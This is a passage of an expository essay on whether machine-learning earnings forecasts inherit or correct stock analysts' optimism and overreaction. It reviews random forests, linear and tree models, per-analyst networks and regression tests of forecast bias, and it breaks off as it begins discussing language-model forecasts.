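Finance researchers have trained many models to predict the earnings that companies later reported. Analysts' forecasts are used only as inputs, if at all. Tests of these models therefore show how well a machine can correct analysts' optimism. They can't show whether a machine trained to imitate analysts would copy that optimism, because these models' training doesn't reward agreement with analysts. For these models, the theory predicts a pass-through close to zero if the bias is stable and visible in the inputs.

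### A random forest that uses analysts' forecasts

The model by van Binsbergen and colleagues is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits companies into groups, using the input and cut-off that most reduce squared error at each step. It then predicts the average reported earnings of each group. In one example tree, the first split is on the previous period's earnings. The average is 6 cents a share for the 57% of companies below the cut-off and 73 cents for the 43% above it. Later splits divide these groups further.

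A single tree with many splits tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. The forest averages the predictions of 2,000 trees, each with at most seven successive splits and each grown on a random 1% of the observations. Each split can use only an input from a random subset. This makes the trees less alike, so more of their errors cancel.

The inputs are:

- the company's last reported earnings, its share price and its recent return
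- 67 financial ratios, such as dividend yield and book-to-market (the accounting value of the company divided by its market value)
- the unemployment rate and the growth of consumption, GDP and industrial production, in the versions available at the time
- analysts' current forecasts.

Van Binsbergen's team made new forecasts every month. They trained the model on the most recent year of data, or the most recent two years for forecasts two years ahead. A short window helps when the experts' bias drifts, because the training data contains only recent bias. But a single unusual year can make up the whole training set.

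| Forecast made | Analysts' mean signed error | Model's mean signed error | Pass-through | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | +2.8 cents | 0.0 cents | about 0 | 6% |
| Two quarters ahead | +5.3 cents | −0.1 cents | −0.02 | 8% |
| Three quarters ahead | +7.2 cents | +0.2 cents | 0.03 | 8% |
| One year ahead | +15.4 cents | +2.7 cents | 0.18 | 2% |
| Two years ahead | +38.4 cents | −0.4 cents | −0.01 | 6% |

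None of the model's mean errors is statistically distinguishable from zero. The two-year figure is much less precise than it looks, since an average error of up to 11 cents in either direction would also fit the data. The corresponding range for pass-through is about −0.3 to 0.3, which still rules out full inheritance.

The forest's gains in accuracy are small, and at the two longer horizons, subtracting a constant from every analyst forecast would have done slightly better. At two years, subtracting 38.4 cents would have cut analysts' mean squared error from 2.009 to 1.862, compared with 1.897 for the forest. At one year, subtracting 15.4 cents would have given 0.662, compared with 0.670 for the forest. The comparison is unfair to the forest because nobody knew those constants in advance, but it does show that removing average optimism is enough to explain the forest's whole advantage at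 these horizons. At the quarterly horizons, a constant would account for between a sixth and a half of the gain. The rest must come from discounting noise or from correcting errors specific to certain kinds of company.

### Why a biased forecast is still useful

Analysts' forecasts were the most important input to the forest, accounting for about 20% of the reduction in squared error from all the splits, compared with 15% for past earnings and 10% for the share price.

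Van Binsbergen and colleagues treat an analyst's forecast as the sum of public information, private information and bias. The model can get the public information from other inputs and learn to subtract the bias, but no other input contains the private information.

Suppose two companies have identical accounts, and analysts forecast earnings of $2.40 a share for one and $1.90 for the other. Both forecasts are 40 cents too high, and the companies report $2.00 and $1.50. A model without the forecasts would have to make the same prediction for both companies. If it predicted $1.75, it would miss each by 25 cents. A model that subtracts 40 cents from each forecast gets both right. This model relies entirely on the analysts' forecasts but has a pass-through of zero, so heavy use of expert forecasts is not in itself a sign of inherited bias.

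### Share returns, share issues and a look-ahead error

The gap between an analyst's forecast and the forest's is an estimate of the analyst's bias. Investors could in principle act on it, because the forest makes its forecasts before companies report. Van Binsbergen and colleagues divided this gap by the share price, averaged it over the five horizons, and sorted companies into five groups each month. Shares in the group with the least estimated optimism returned 1.32% the following month, while those in the group with the most lost 0.14%. Companies in the most optimistic group also increased their number of shares by about 6.5% a year, compared with 0.6% for those in the least optimistic group. Van Binsbergen and colleagues think managers can tell when analysts are too optimistic and issue shares while the price is high.

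In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) attribute the trading profits to look-ahead bias, meaning the model used information investors didn't yet have. When they removed the bias, the excess return disappeared, and neither other machine learning models nor combinations of models restored it. If they are right, the results are weaker evidence that the forest identifies real mistakes by analysts. Van Binsbergen's team posted a corrigendum to their paper in January 2025.

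Look-ahead bias is easy to introduce when forecasts take years to resolve. An analyst's March 2001 forecast of 2002 earnings can't become a training example until the company reports in early 2003. If a program files that example under the date of the forecast, a model meant to use only data available in late 2001 will be trained on 2002 earnings.

I would therefore treat the pass-through figures in the table as a best case, because a model with early access to some outcomes will look less biased than one without it. The criticism is about trading profits and doesn't establish how much the mean errors would change. The link with share issues depends on the same estimates of bias.

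### Linear forecasts

The main alternative to the forest is a linear model that Eric So published in 2013. Cao and You (2021), in *Fundamental Analysis via Machine Learning*, write it out as a regression that predicts next year's earnings per share from these facts about a company:

- its current earnings, if positive, and whether it made a loss
- its accruals (profit it has recorded but not yet received in cash), with separate weights for positive and negative values
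- the growth of its assets
- whether it pays a dividend, and how much
- its book-to-market ratio and share price.

Analysts' forecasts aren't among the inputs. So used the model to study the predictable part of analysts' errors and its effect on share prices.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues object that most of the resulting ability to predict returns disappears after 2000. They attribute this to the choice of variables. Earlier research had already found that these variables worked well in much of the same data, so the test was not entirely out of sample. They also found the linear forecasts less accurate than the analysts' own.

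A model's earnings forecasts can be less accurate than analysts' forecasts and still appear to reveal the analysts' mistakes. Suppose a linear model predicts higher earnings than analysts do for companies with cheap shares, and cheap shares happen to do well during the sample period. The gap between the two forecasts will then predict returns, even if the analysts were right about earnings. It will stop predicting returns once cheap shares stop doing well. This is a good reason not to use share returns as the main test of whether a model has found a bias.

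Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, however, find that linear models forecast as accurately as the forest and produce better trading profits, which weakens the case against linear models. This fits the theory fairly well, because a linear model with an intercept is enough to remove a constant bias. A flexible model has an advantage only if the bias varies across companies in a complicated way and the data are good enough to estimate that variation.

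### Models that use only company accounts

A model that never receives an analyst's forecast can't inherit the analyst's bias, though it may make other errors. Cao and You built several such models. Their inputs were 28 items from companies' financial statements, such as inventories and tax expenses, plus the change in each item since the previous year. The data covered 134,154 company-years from 1975 to 2019.

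They compared the models with a "random walk", the rule that next year's earnings will equal this year's. This rule is surprisingly hard to beat. The best of five existing models, including So's, had an average absolute error only 3% lower than the rule's.

| Model | Reduction in average absolute error, compared with a random walk |
|---|---|
| Best existing model | 3.1% |
| Three linear machine learning models | 5.8% to 6.3% |
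| Neural network | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 8.6% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 8.9% |
| Average of the last three | 9.9% |

(Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors.) The gain was larger for companies that are hard to forecast, at 15% for the fifth of companies with the most volatile earnings. The tree models also learned from the data that losses are less persistent than profits, which researchers usually have to build into a linear model by hand.

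Cao and You then isolated the part of the machine forecasts that current earnings and the five existing models couldn't explain, and found that it predicted analysts' errors. All of it came from published accounts, so analysts had apparently paid too little attention to information available to them. This looks more like a failure to process detail than a result of incentives, which many explanations of analysts' optimism involve. A model trained on analysts' forecasts would probably repeat the error.

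Such models are not necessarily more accurate than analysts. *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2021) describes a very simple method of finding companies whose earnings followed a similar path in the past and looking at what happened to them next. Where analysts' data were available, the method's forecasts were about as accurate as theirs. Larger tests have been less favorable to models that don't use analysts' forecasts.

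### One network for each analyst

The models so far correct the consensus or do without it. Chhaochharia and colleagues instead corrected each analyst separately, on the theory that individual habits are easier to predict than the errors of a group. The method has three steps:

1. For each analyst, train a small neural network to predict the analyst's next signed error from the last four errors and the number of days left in the forecast period.
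2. Subtract the predicted error from the analyst's new forecast.
3. Combine the corrected forecasts into a new consensus.

They also considered each analyst's experience and how many companies and industries the analyst followed, but these added almost nothing. For comparison, they fitted a linear model to each analyst, and both kinds of model to all analysts at once using facts about the companies. The last column of the table shows how far the predicted errors were from the real ones for models trained on data from before 2010 and tested on 2010–2019.

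| Model | Direction of the analyst's error correct, full sample | Average miss, 2010–2019 (% of share price) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all analysts together | 51% | 0.297 |
| Neural network, all analysts together | 59% | 0.280 |
| Linear, one per analyst | 54% | 0.338 |
| Neural network, one per analyst | 64% | 0.259 |

The later-period results are more trustworthy than the full-sample ones. For the full sample, the researchers split the data at random, so a network could be trained and tested on different forecasts from the same quarter. Because companies' earnings surprises in a quarter are related, this would make the test too easy.

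Knicker and colleagues found little sign that some analysts are reliably more accurate than others. That can be consistent with these results, because equally accurate analysts can have different biases. If one analyst is always 5 cents too high and another is always 5 cents too low, they are equally accurate, but a model can correct both.

The corrected consensus was 24% more accurate than the one from the linear benchmark model. It also correctly predicted whether a company would beat or miss the original consensus 68% of the time, against 54% for the linear model. But companies beat the consensus much more often than they miss it. Among S&P 500 companies, the recent five-year average is 78%, so always predicting a beat would have been right more than 68% of the time there. The proportion was lower in earlier decades and among smaller companies, so the networks may well have done better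 than that rule over the whole sample. Chhaochharia and colleagues report the size and direction of errors but not the mean signed error of the corrected consensus, which is needed to measure pass-through.

### More than 3,000 ways to build the model

Researchers who compare machine forecasts with analysts' forecasts have reached different conclusions, partly because they make different technical choices. Campbell, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Expectations Matter*, tested 3,024 combinations of those choices, and 80% produced less accurate forecasts than analysts did. In an earlier draft, part of Ham's dissertation, *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning* (2024), the figure was nearly 90%.

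The draft gives most of the detail. It covers forecasts from 1990 to 2020, for the next quarter and for two years ahead, with around 2,400 companies in a typical month. The measure is the analysts' absolute error minus the model's, as a share of the stock price. The table converts this to cents for a $10 share and shows how much each choice improved accuracy on average. (All quarterly errors in the draft are multiplied by four to make them comparable with annual ones.)

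| Choice | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimize absolute error in training instead of squared error | 63 cents |
| Tune the model on later data than it was trained on, not on a random sample | 15 cents |
| Predict the analysts' error instead of earnings | 12 cents |
| Include analysts' forecasts among the inputs | 7 cents |
| Use the better of two training windows | 3 cents |

The first figure is very large, since the median company with a $10 share price earns or loses about 60 cents per share a year. A few companies with extreme losses can dominate squared error and make the predictions for other companies worse. Most of the models that failed therefore probably did so because they handled outliers badly, and the 80% figure isn't evidence that most models inherit analysts' bias.

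Analysts' forecasts made a large difference even to the best models. The table shows the advantage over analysts for gradient-boosted trees, the most accurate of the six methods tested.

| Role of analysts' forecasts | Next quarter | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | none | 2.1 cents |
| One input among many | 0.9 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Starting point, which the model corrects | 1.9 cents | 6.0 cents |

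Without analysts' forecasts as inputs, none of the six methods beat analysts for the next quarter, and only boosted trees beat them two years ahead. When the models predicted the analysts' error, all six beat analysts at both horizons. A random forest that predicted earnings directly, with analysts' forecasts among its inputs, was less accurate than analysts at both horizons. Van Binsbergen and colleagues used a similar design to this last one, but measured accuracy by squared error.

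The most accurate design, which starts from the analysts' forecast and predicts its error, keeps part of the analysts' bias wherever data are scarce. Regularization pulls predictions towards the average company in a model that predicts earnings directly, but in a model that predicts analysts' errors it shrinks the correction, which leaves the prediction closer to the analysts' forecast. Suppose analysts' forecasts are 20 cents too high for a small group of companies, and regularization shrinks the model's correction for that group by 30%. The model subtracts 14 cents, so 6 cents of the bias remain, a pass-through of 0.3.

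#### Which errors the best model corrects

According to the published paper, the errors that the best model corrects relate mostly to analysts' previous errors, the level of earnings they forecast, and the share price. Only some of these relationships are linear. Previous errors are useful because analysts tend to repeat them, and the share price probably helps because investors already discount some of the analysts' optimism. Campbell and colleagues find that share prices reflect most of the correction and take up to nine months to reflect the rest.

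In the draft, the model's lead was greater for companies that were small, had several lines of business, or had volatile share prices. It was also greater for companies that had raised more outside finance in forecasts two years ahead, but not in those for the next quarter. This fits the explanation that conflicts of interest make analysts optimistic, mainly in long-range forecasts.

#### Where the lead remains

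The model's lead was much larger for small companies. For the smallest fifth of companies, it was 5.7 cents for the next quarter and 17.1 cents for two years ahead. For the largest fifth, which make up 87% of the market's value, it was 0.6 cents at both horizons. Zhongjin Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?* (2026) that this is because analysts who follow a large company can check their work against many others' forecasts, while the only analyst covering a small company can't.

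The lead was also larger for forecasts made further ahead. For quarterly earnings, it was 0.9 cents one month before the announcement and 2.7 cents three months before. For annual earnings, it was 5.2 cents a year before the announcement and peaked at 6.7 cents around 19 months before.

The models' lead over analysts has narrowed over time. In the last ten years of the sample, which ended in December 2020, it averaged 1.1 cents for the next quarter and 3.3 cents for two years ahead, a little over half the full-period averages. The published paper reports that the lead is still substantial for small companies. Analysts also pulled further ahead of the random walk, so the lead seems to have narrowed partly because their forecasts improved, not just because the models got worse. Ham thinks analysts may be using machine learning to remove their own errors, but describes the evidence as circumstantial.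 If they are, a model trained on older data could now overcorrect.

The lead tends to fall around the end of recessions. Analysts can anticipate a recovery that a model has no basis for predicting from the past data it was trained on. Adding the four macroeconomic variables that van Binsbergen's team used didn't help.

If luck helped to pick the best of 3,024 models, that model will look better than it is, but this is a fairly minor concern here. When the researchers split the sample into decades, the top models in every decade shared the same four design choices: boosted trees, absolute error, tuning on later data, and correction of the analysts' forecast.

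### Analysts, machine and actual growth

In *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*, Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of inputs to forecast earnings growth. They trained a model on data from 1970 to 2005, then forecast growth for 2005–2023 using only information that investors had at each point. The inputs included 92 macroeconomic indicators, 147 financial market variables, surprises in US Federal Reserve policy, and measures of sentiment from about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles.

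The model also starts from the human survey forecast. It can depart from that forecast only if doing so improved accuracy in a validation test immediately beforehand. Otherwise, it repeats the forecast, including any bias.

In the chart that accompanies the NBER summary, analysts' forecasts stay at around 10–20% growth a year for most of the period. Actual growth swings widely, and at the worst point of the 2008 financial crisis earnings fell by about a third. The machine's forecasts follow actual earnings much more closely and also fall in both recessions, but they still lag somewhat at major turning points. Overall, they were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's.

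That is a far bigger gain than in the company-level studies. One likely reason is that errors specific to single companies mostly cancel in a market-wide figure, so shared optimism makes up more of the remaining error. The model also relied on credit and bond-market signals that analysts had neglected, whereas Ham's test included only four broad macroeconomic indicators. However, much of the advantage comes from turbulent periods, and the sample contains only two recessions, too few to establish how well the model would handle the next one.

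### Is the machine benchmark unbiased?

Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe their forecasts as a "statistically optimal and unbiased" benchmark for analysts. The forecasts' mean errors only partly support this description, even setting aside the look-ahead problem.

At one year, the forest's forecasts were 2.7 cents too high. If that is a real error and not chance, the benchmark understates analysts' optimism. The gap between analysts and the forest averages 12.6 cents, while the gap between analysts and reported earnings is 15.4. In general, if a model's pass-through is $k$ and the experts' bias is $b$, then using the model as the benchmark gives

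$$\text{measured bias} = b - kb = (1-k)\,b$$

A benchmark that inherited half of the experts' bias would make them look half as biased as they are. Reported earnings don't have this problem, but they come out too late to show which current forecasts are too high.

The average error over 34 years can also be zero even if the errors in particular years are large. Suppose analysts are 20 cents too high in normal years and 60 cents too high in a recession, and a model subtracts the previous year's bias from their forecasts. The model will be right in most years, 40 cents too high in the recession and 40 cents too low the year after. Its mean error is zero, but its pass-through is 0.67 in the recession and −2 the following year. A model with a one-year training window is particularly prone to such errors.

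The best model in *Expectations Matter* was trained on absolute error, which teaches a model to predict the median outcome, so it isn't designed to have a mean error of zero. For skewed earnings, the median is usually above the mean. In the earlier example of a company with one disastrous year in ten, such a model would make the same forecast as an analyst who wants the smallest average miss. Its pass-through would be 1 even though it had copied nothing. The draft reports that absolute-error training also gave better results when the researchers scored the models by squared error. The protection against outliers evidently outweighed the loss of unbiasedness.

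A model can be right on average and still make errors that depend on recent news. The 2025 revision of *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) reports that machine forecasts had almost no average bias at the one-year horizon but overreacted strongly to news at the two-year horizon.

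## Why earnings models can overreact without copying analysts

In *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, Murray Frank, Jing Gao and Keer Yang find that models trained on reported earnings overreact to news, revising their forecasts too far in response, even though such training doesn't teach them to imitate analysts. The paper's November 2025 version attributes this to noisy data and regularization, not to anything the models learned from analysts.

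### The Coibion–Gorodnichenko test

Researchers usually measure overreaction with a test that the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published in 2015. It is a regression of the forecast error on the last forecast revision:

$$y_{t+1} - F_t = a + \gamma\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $F_t$ is the current forecast of next year's earnings $y_{t+1}$, and $F_{t-1}$ is the forecast of the same earnings made a year earlier. The forecaster knows the revision when making the current forecast, so if the revision predicts the error, the forecaster has used some information badly.

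The error in this test is the outcome minus the forecast, the reverse of the signed error used so far, so a negative $\gamma$ means overreaction and a positive one means underreaction. The earlier table on fine-tuned language models showed the same kind of coefficient with the opposite sign. Suppose a forecast rises from $1.00 to $1.20 and the intercept $a$ is zero. Earnings then average about 7 cents below the new forecast if $\gamma$ is −0.37, and 10 cents above it if $\gamma$ is +0.5.

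Constant optimism goes into the intercept, so a forecaster who is 38 cents too high every year can pass the test perfectly.

On this test, Frank, Gao and Yang's machine forecasts overreacted only at two years, while analysts underreacted at one year and showed almost no bias at two. Copying alone can't produce the machine forecasts' pattern, even though the analysts' consensus was among the model's inputs. A model that responded to news exactly as analysts did would have underreacted at one year and shown little bias at two.

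However, the model could still be copying analysts to some extent. Its coefficient is lower than theirs at both horizons, as it would be if the model copied their response to news and added some overreaction of its own. At one year, the copied response and the added overreaction could roughly cancel out.

### Noise pulls one way and shrinkage the other

Frank, Gao and Yang explain the overreaction with a model that contains no psychology. Earnings $y_t$, measured as a deviation from their normal level, have variance $V$ and year-to-year persistence $\rho$. The forecaster sees only a noisy signal, $s_t = y_t + n_t$, where the noise $n_t$ has variance $N$ and persistence $\phi$.

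The forecaster multiplies the latest signal by a weight that comes from ridge regression, a form of regularization that adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the denominator:

$$F_t = \beta s_t, \qquad \beta = \frac{\rho V}{V + N + \lambda}$$

A year earlier, the forecast of the same outcome was $\rho\beta s_{t-1}$, because a signal that is one year older is less informative by a factor of $\rho$. The revision is therefore $\beta(s_t - \rho s_{t-1})$. Dividing its covariance with the error by its own variance gives the test coefficient:

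$$\gamma = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\lambda \;-\; \rho(\rho-\phi)\,N}{(1-\rho^2)\,V + (1+\rho^2-2\rho\phi)\,N}$$

In the numerator, the noise term makes the coefficient negative as long as noise fades faster than earnings do ($\phi < \rho$), while the penalty term makes it more positive.

If earnings have a persistence of 0.9 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a persistence of 0 and a variance of 0.5, the formula becomes $(0.19\lambda - 0.405)/1.095$.

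| Penalty | Weight on the latest signal | Test coefficient | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2.1 | 0.25 | about 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.16 | +0.32 | 0.75 |

So in this model, regularization biases the forecasts towards underreaction, and overreaction is strongest without it. The formula is compatible with Frank, Gao and Yang's broader claim that a forecaster can fail tests of rationality by sensibly accepting some bias to reduce noise, but it doesn't support the narrower idea that shrinking a model's estimates makes it overreact.

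With a penalty of 1, the older "levels" test would give the opposite diagnosis from the revision test. The levels test regresses the outcome on the forecast, and a good forecast has a slope of 1. Here the slope is 2.5 / 1.5, or 1.67, which means the forecasts move too little. The revision test gives −0.20 for the same forecasts, which indicates overreaction.

The mean squared errors in the table also increase steadily with the penalty, because the algebra assumes the forecaster knows the true variances. Shrinkage improves accuracy only when a model has to estimate its weights from limited data, and the formula leaves that benefit out.

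The formula doesn't explain the difference between the one-year and two-year results either. If the same signal, noise and penalty apply at both horizons, the extra year multiplies the revision and the predictable part of the error by the same factor, so the coefficient doesn't change. Something must differ between the horizons, such as how noisy the useful inputs are or how heavily the model shrinks them.

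### A forecaster with a memory would pass

The forecaster in this model overreacts because it uses only the latest signal. Suppose last year's signal was 0 and this year's is 10. With no penalty, the forecast rises from 0 to 6. But last year's signal suggests that some of this year's 10 is noise. The best forecast from both signals is 4.3, so the rise to 6 is too large by 1.7 on average.

Using more of the history improves the test result and the accuracy together:

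| Signals used, with no penalty | Test coefficient | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | −0.37 | 0.46 |
| Latest two | −0.18 | 0.38 |
| Whole history | 0 | 0.36 |

The last row is the standard optimal method for such a series, which moves its estimate of current earnings about 42% of the way from its previous expectation to the value the new signal shows. Its errors are unrelated to anything it knew beforehand, including its own revision. A forecaster in this set-up can therefore fail by ignoring old signals, which causes overreaction, or through shrinkage, which offsets that overreaction and, when strong enough, causes underreaction. In the paper's argument, "optimal" means optimal for a forecaster restricted to one signal.

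It is harder to say how restricted real earnings models are. In the March 2025 version, the inputs included the last annual earnings and the last three quarters' earnings, so the model had some history, but it didn't have last year's consensus or its own previous forecast. Regularization may also matter indirectly, because methods that discard weak inputs could drop older signals that each add little. The model would then behave more like the one in the first row. Ridge regression shrinks weights without dropping any, so the formula can't show this effect.

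### The evidence for the mechanism

Frank, Gao and Yang report three tests on real data and a simulation. For each setting in the simulation, they generated 100 artificial data sets of 1,000 companies each and made the forecasts with ridge regression.

| Change to the simulated economy | Share of data sets with a positive coefficient |
|---|---|
| Baseline (all analysts rational, penalty of 1,000) | 51% |
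| Penalty cut to 50 | 49% |
| Penalty raised to 6,000 | 57% |
| A great deal of noise added to one input | 30% |
| Half of analysts overreact | 50% |
| All analysts overreact | 50% |

The directions of these results agree with the formula, but with only 100 data sets, chance alone moves the shares by about 5 points. Only the noise result clearly differs from the baseline, and its average coefficient was tiny, about −0.0005. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the mechanism, not to match real companies, so the simulation gives no evidence of effects as large as those in the algebra.

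The first test on real data varies the strength of regularization. The March 2025 version did this with gradient-boosted trees and a different measure of overreaction. It regressed forecast errors on each company's investment that year as a share of its assets. Companies invest more in good times, so a negative coefficient means forecasts are too high after good news. The learning rate sets how much of the remaining error each new tree corrects, and a lower rate means more regularization.

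| Forecaster | Coefficient on investment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | −0.142 | 1.32 |
| Trees, learning rate 0.5 | −0.092 | 1.32 |
| Trees, learning rate 0.4 | −0.098 | 1.29 |
| Trees, learning rate 0.1 | −0.107 | 1.26 |
| Trees, learning rate 0.01 | +0.028 (not significant) | 2.58 |

Overreaction disappears at the lowest learning rate, but the model also responds much less to everything. With 50 trees, a rate of 0.01 moves predictions at most about 40% of the way from the average to the fitted value, compared with over 99% at a rate of 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the coefficients barely differ. The March version emphasized this upper range and concluded that less regularization reduces overreaction. An earlier account by one of the researchers, UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Machine Learning Algos vs. Wall Street Stock Analysts*, reported the opposite,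 that overreaction fell when they lowered the learning rate. The table is consistent with both readings, so it is weak evidence for either.

The second test compares companies with cleaner and noisier signals, since the formula predicts more overreaction where signals are noisier. This is the more useful prediction because it concerns the term that creates the overreaction. But human forecasters who relied too much on the latest signal would show the same pattern, so the comparison can't show that regularization is responsible.

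The third test is a natural experiment that compares analysts' forecasts before and after 2013, by which time free machine learning software had become popular. Frank, Gao and Yang used the degrees and skills listed on LinkedIn to class 173 of 858 analysts as technically trained. If these analysts took up the new tools, their forecasts should have become more like a machine's. The technical analysts' coefficient fell by 0.167, towards overreaction. But the other analysts' coefficient fell by 0.121, so almost three quarters of the shift also happened in the group less likely to use machine learning.

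Even the remaining difference of 0.046 is hard to interpret. A statistics degree shows only that an analyst could use machine learning. The two groups also follow different companies. And the sample includes only analysts who were still publishing in 2018, so everyone in the earlier period stayed in the job for at least another five years.

### An earlier explanation

According to the March version, the overreaction was "primarily due to biases in the training data", meaning that some analysts and managers overreact and their forecasts and decisions are among the model's inputs.

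Biased inputs alone do not necessarily make a model overreact in general. Suppose half of all analysts respond correctly to news, half respond twice as strongly, and nothing in the model's inputs distinguishes the two groups. Least squares then multiplies every analyst's forecast by 0.6. The model's forecasts respond 20% too strongly where the analyst overreacted and 40% too weakly where the analyst was right, which averages to a response 10% too weak. To produce general overreaction, the March version added an assumption that the overreacting forecasts are also noisier, so that a regularized model corrects them too little.

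Its main evidence was a simulation of 200 data sets. When a third of companies overreacted, 58% of the statistically significant coefficients were negative, compared with 51% when none did. The researchers described this as an 87.5% fall in overreaction, because the excess over 50% dropped from 8 points to 1. But fewer than a fifth of the coefficients were significant, so the comparison is between roughly 20 negative coefficients out of 34 and 18 out of 36, a difference that chance could easily produce.

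By November the explanation had moved from biased data to noise and regularization, the main measure had changed from investment to forecast revisions, and a new simulation had shown that the share of overreacting analysts made almost no difference. The interpretation of the analyst comparison had also reversed. In March, the technical analysts' coefficient on investment shrank from −0.181 to −0.109 after 2013, which the researchers took as a sign that machine learning reduces overreaction. When they matched the companies more closely, the coefficient barely shrank (from −0.161 to −0.153). In November, the same event appears to have increased overreaction. The two measures capture different things, but a result that reverses when the measure changes is weak evidence either way.

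### Other explanations of overreaction

Noise in the forecasts can also make the coefficient negative. If an analyst's new forecast happens to be 5 cents too high, the revision is 5 cents too large and the error is 5 cents lower, so the two move in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster responds to news perfectly on average, and the revisions would have a variance of 1 without noise. If each forecast also contains independent noise with a variance of 0.5, the coefficient is −0.5 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or −0.25.

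In the published version of their paper (2024), de Silva and Thesmar show that noise which grows with the forecast horizon can flip the coefficient's sign at longer horizons, regardless of whether forecasters over- or underreact. That could explain why the coefficient for analysts in Frank, Gao and Yang's data indicates underreaction at one year but is roughly zero at two. The analysts may still underreact at two years, with noise cancelling out the effect on the coefficient.

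A model retrained each year will also revise its forecasts partly because its estimated weights have changed, and with limited data some of that change is noise. This noise might make the model appear to overreact even if it has access to the full history.

Averaging removes much of this noise from a consensus, so comparing a single machine with a consensus of analysts is not like for like. In *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, Sung (2021) tries to explain why consensus forecasts tend to move too little while individual forecasts move too much. Suppose some news justifies a 10-cent increase, and analysts who are unsure how well they have understood it move by 6 cents on average. The consensus then underreacts by 4 cents. Yet if each analyst has discounted the news correctly for their own uncertainty, their individual coefficients are zero. To make those coefficients negative,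 Sung adds a further error, imperfect memory of older information. People who remember the past poorly have to rely more on the latest news. The forecaster in the ridge model is an extreme case, with no memory at all.

*Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations* (Juodis and Kučinskas, 2023) offers a way to separate bias from noise in survey forecasts. Theories of how people form expectations imply that individual forecasts share a few common movements, so the part of each person's forecasts that those movements don't explain can be used to estimate the noise.

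Psychological explanations of overreaction begin with how people respond to news, rather than with noise. According to the theory of diagnostic expectations, people exaggerate the chance of outcomes that good news has made more likely, so news that justifies raising a forecast by 10 cents might lead them to raise it by 15. Other theories assume that people extrapolate recent trends or are overconfident in their private information. De Silva and Thesmar raise a problem for simple versions of all three. In these theories, forecasters know that earnings drift back towards normal, so their bias should shrink at longer horizons. In the 2021 draft, the estimated bias instead rose with the horizon. At three years, it reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as the analysts' extra information improved it.

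Finally, earnings may be harder to forecast than these models assume. De Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes* that most theories assume simple series with normally distributed shocks, although many economic variables take extreme values far more often than a normal distribution implies. Suppose half of an ordinary change in earnings persists but only a tenth of an extreme one does. A forecaster who assumes that 30% of every change persists will underreact to ordinary changes and overreact to extreme ones. A linear model would make this mistake as readily as a person, while a tree-based model could learn to treat the two differently if it had enough examples of extreme changes.

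### When machine and analyst share a bias

Frank, Gao and Yang's model overreacted as much without analysts' forecasts as with them. In the March data, its coefficient on investment was −0.107 when the inputs included the consensus forecast. When they removed that forecast and retrained the model, the coefficient was −0.111, a difference well within chance. The original coefficient was 0.75 times the analysts' −0.142, but that ratio does not measure inheritance, because the forecasts were not the source of the model's overreaction.

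This is the strongest evidence in either version that machines can overreact without copying analysts, but it has two limits. First, other inputs, such as the share price, may still reflect what analysts and investors believed. Second, the size of the coefficients depends heavily on an adjustment for each company's average error over the whole sample. Without it, both coefficients were only −0.018. The adjustment can itself create some apparent overreaction. When a company beats its forecast, its average error rises, and it may also invest more. The next year's error then tends to look low against that higher average, just after investment has risen. Both sets of forecasts still showed overreaction under a second method designed to deal with this problem.

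The overall ratio also conceals a large difference between two kinds of news:

| Part of the forecast error | Analysts | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across the market | −0.040 | −0.012 | 0.30 |
| Specific to the company | −0.103 | −0.095 | 0.92 |

The machine removed most of the overreaction to market-wide conditions but hardly any of the overreaction to news about single companies. A model that copied all of the analysts' habits would probably have kept both. Noisy signals could plausibly explain the difference, because noise in one company's accounts largely averages out across the market.

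A shared bias is therefore weak evidence of inheritance when the machine and the analysts work from the same noisy accounts and are judged by the same test. It is also weak evidence for a psychological explanation of the analysts' errors, since a program with no psychology can make similar ones. But noise and limited use of history might explain all of the machine's overreaction and only part of the analysts'. The rest could come from incentives or habits of thought that a model trained on analysts' forecasts would still learn.

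## Language models that forecast company earnings

The earnings models in the last two sections had no information about analysts beyond any analyst forecasts in their data. A language model's pretraining data usually includes analysts' reports, and its prompt may include the current consensus forecast. Researchers rarely train these models on earnings and instead prompt them for a forecast. Without such training, nothing specifically rewards a model for agreeing with analysts or with reported earnings, so the theory doesn't clearly predict how much of the analysts' bias passes through to its forecasts.

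If a language model forecasts earnings of $1.20 a share and the company reports $1.00, the 20-cent overestimate could have several causes. The model might have picked up optimism from the analysts' reports it was trained on (inheritance), or stayed too close to an optimistic consensus in its prompt (anchoring). It might have lacked some bad news about the company. Or its developers might have made it optimistic in general during post-training, when they teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *OptimismBench* (2026) attributes the direction of a model's bias to this stage. To tell the causes apart, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed, which few existing studies do.

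### Forecasts without the consensus

Leaving the consensus forecast out of the prompt is the simplest way to rule out anchoring on it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 companies. The model received the text of each release and ten recent balance sheets and income statements. It picked the three most informative sentences from the release, calculated three financial ratios or trends, and forecast earnings per share one year ahead.

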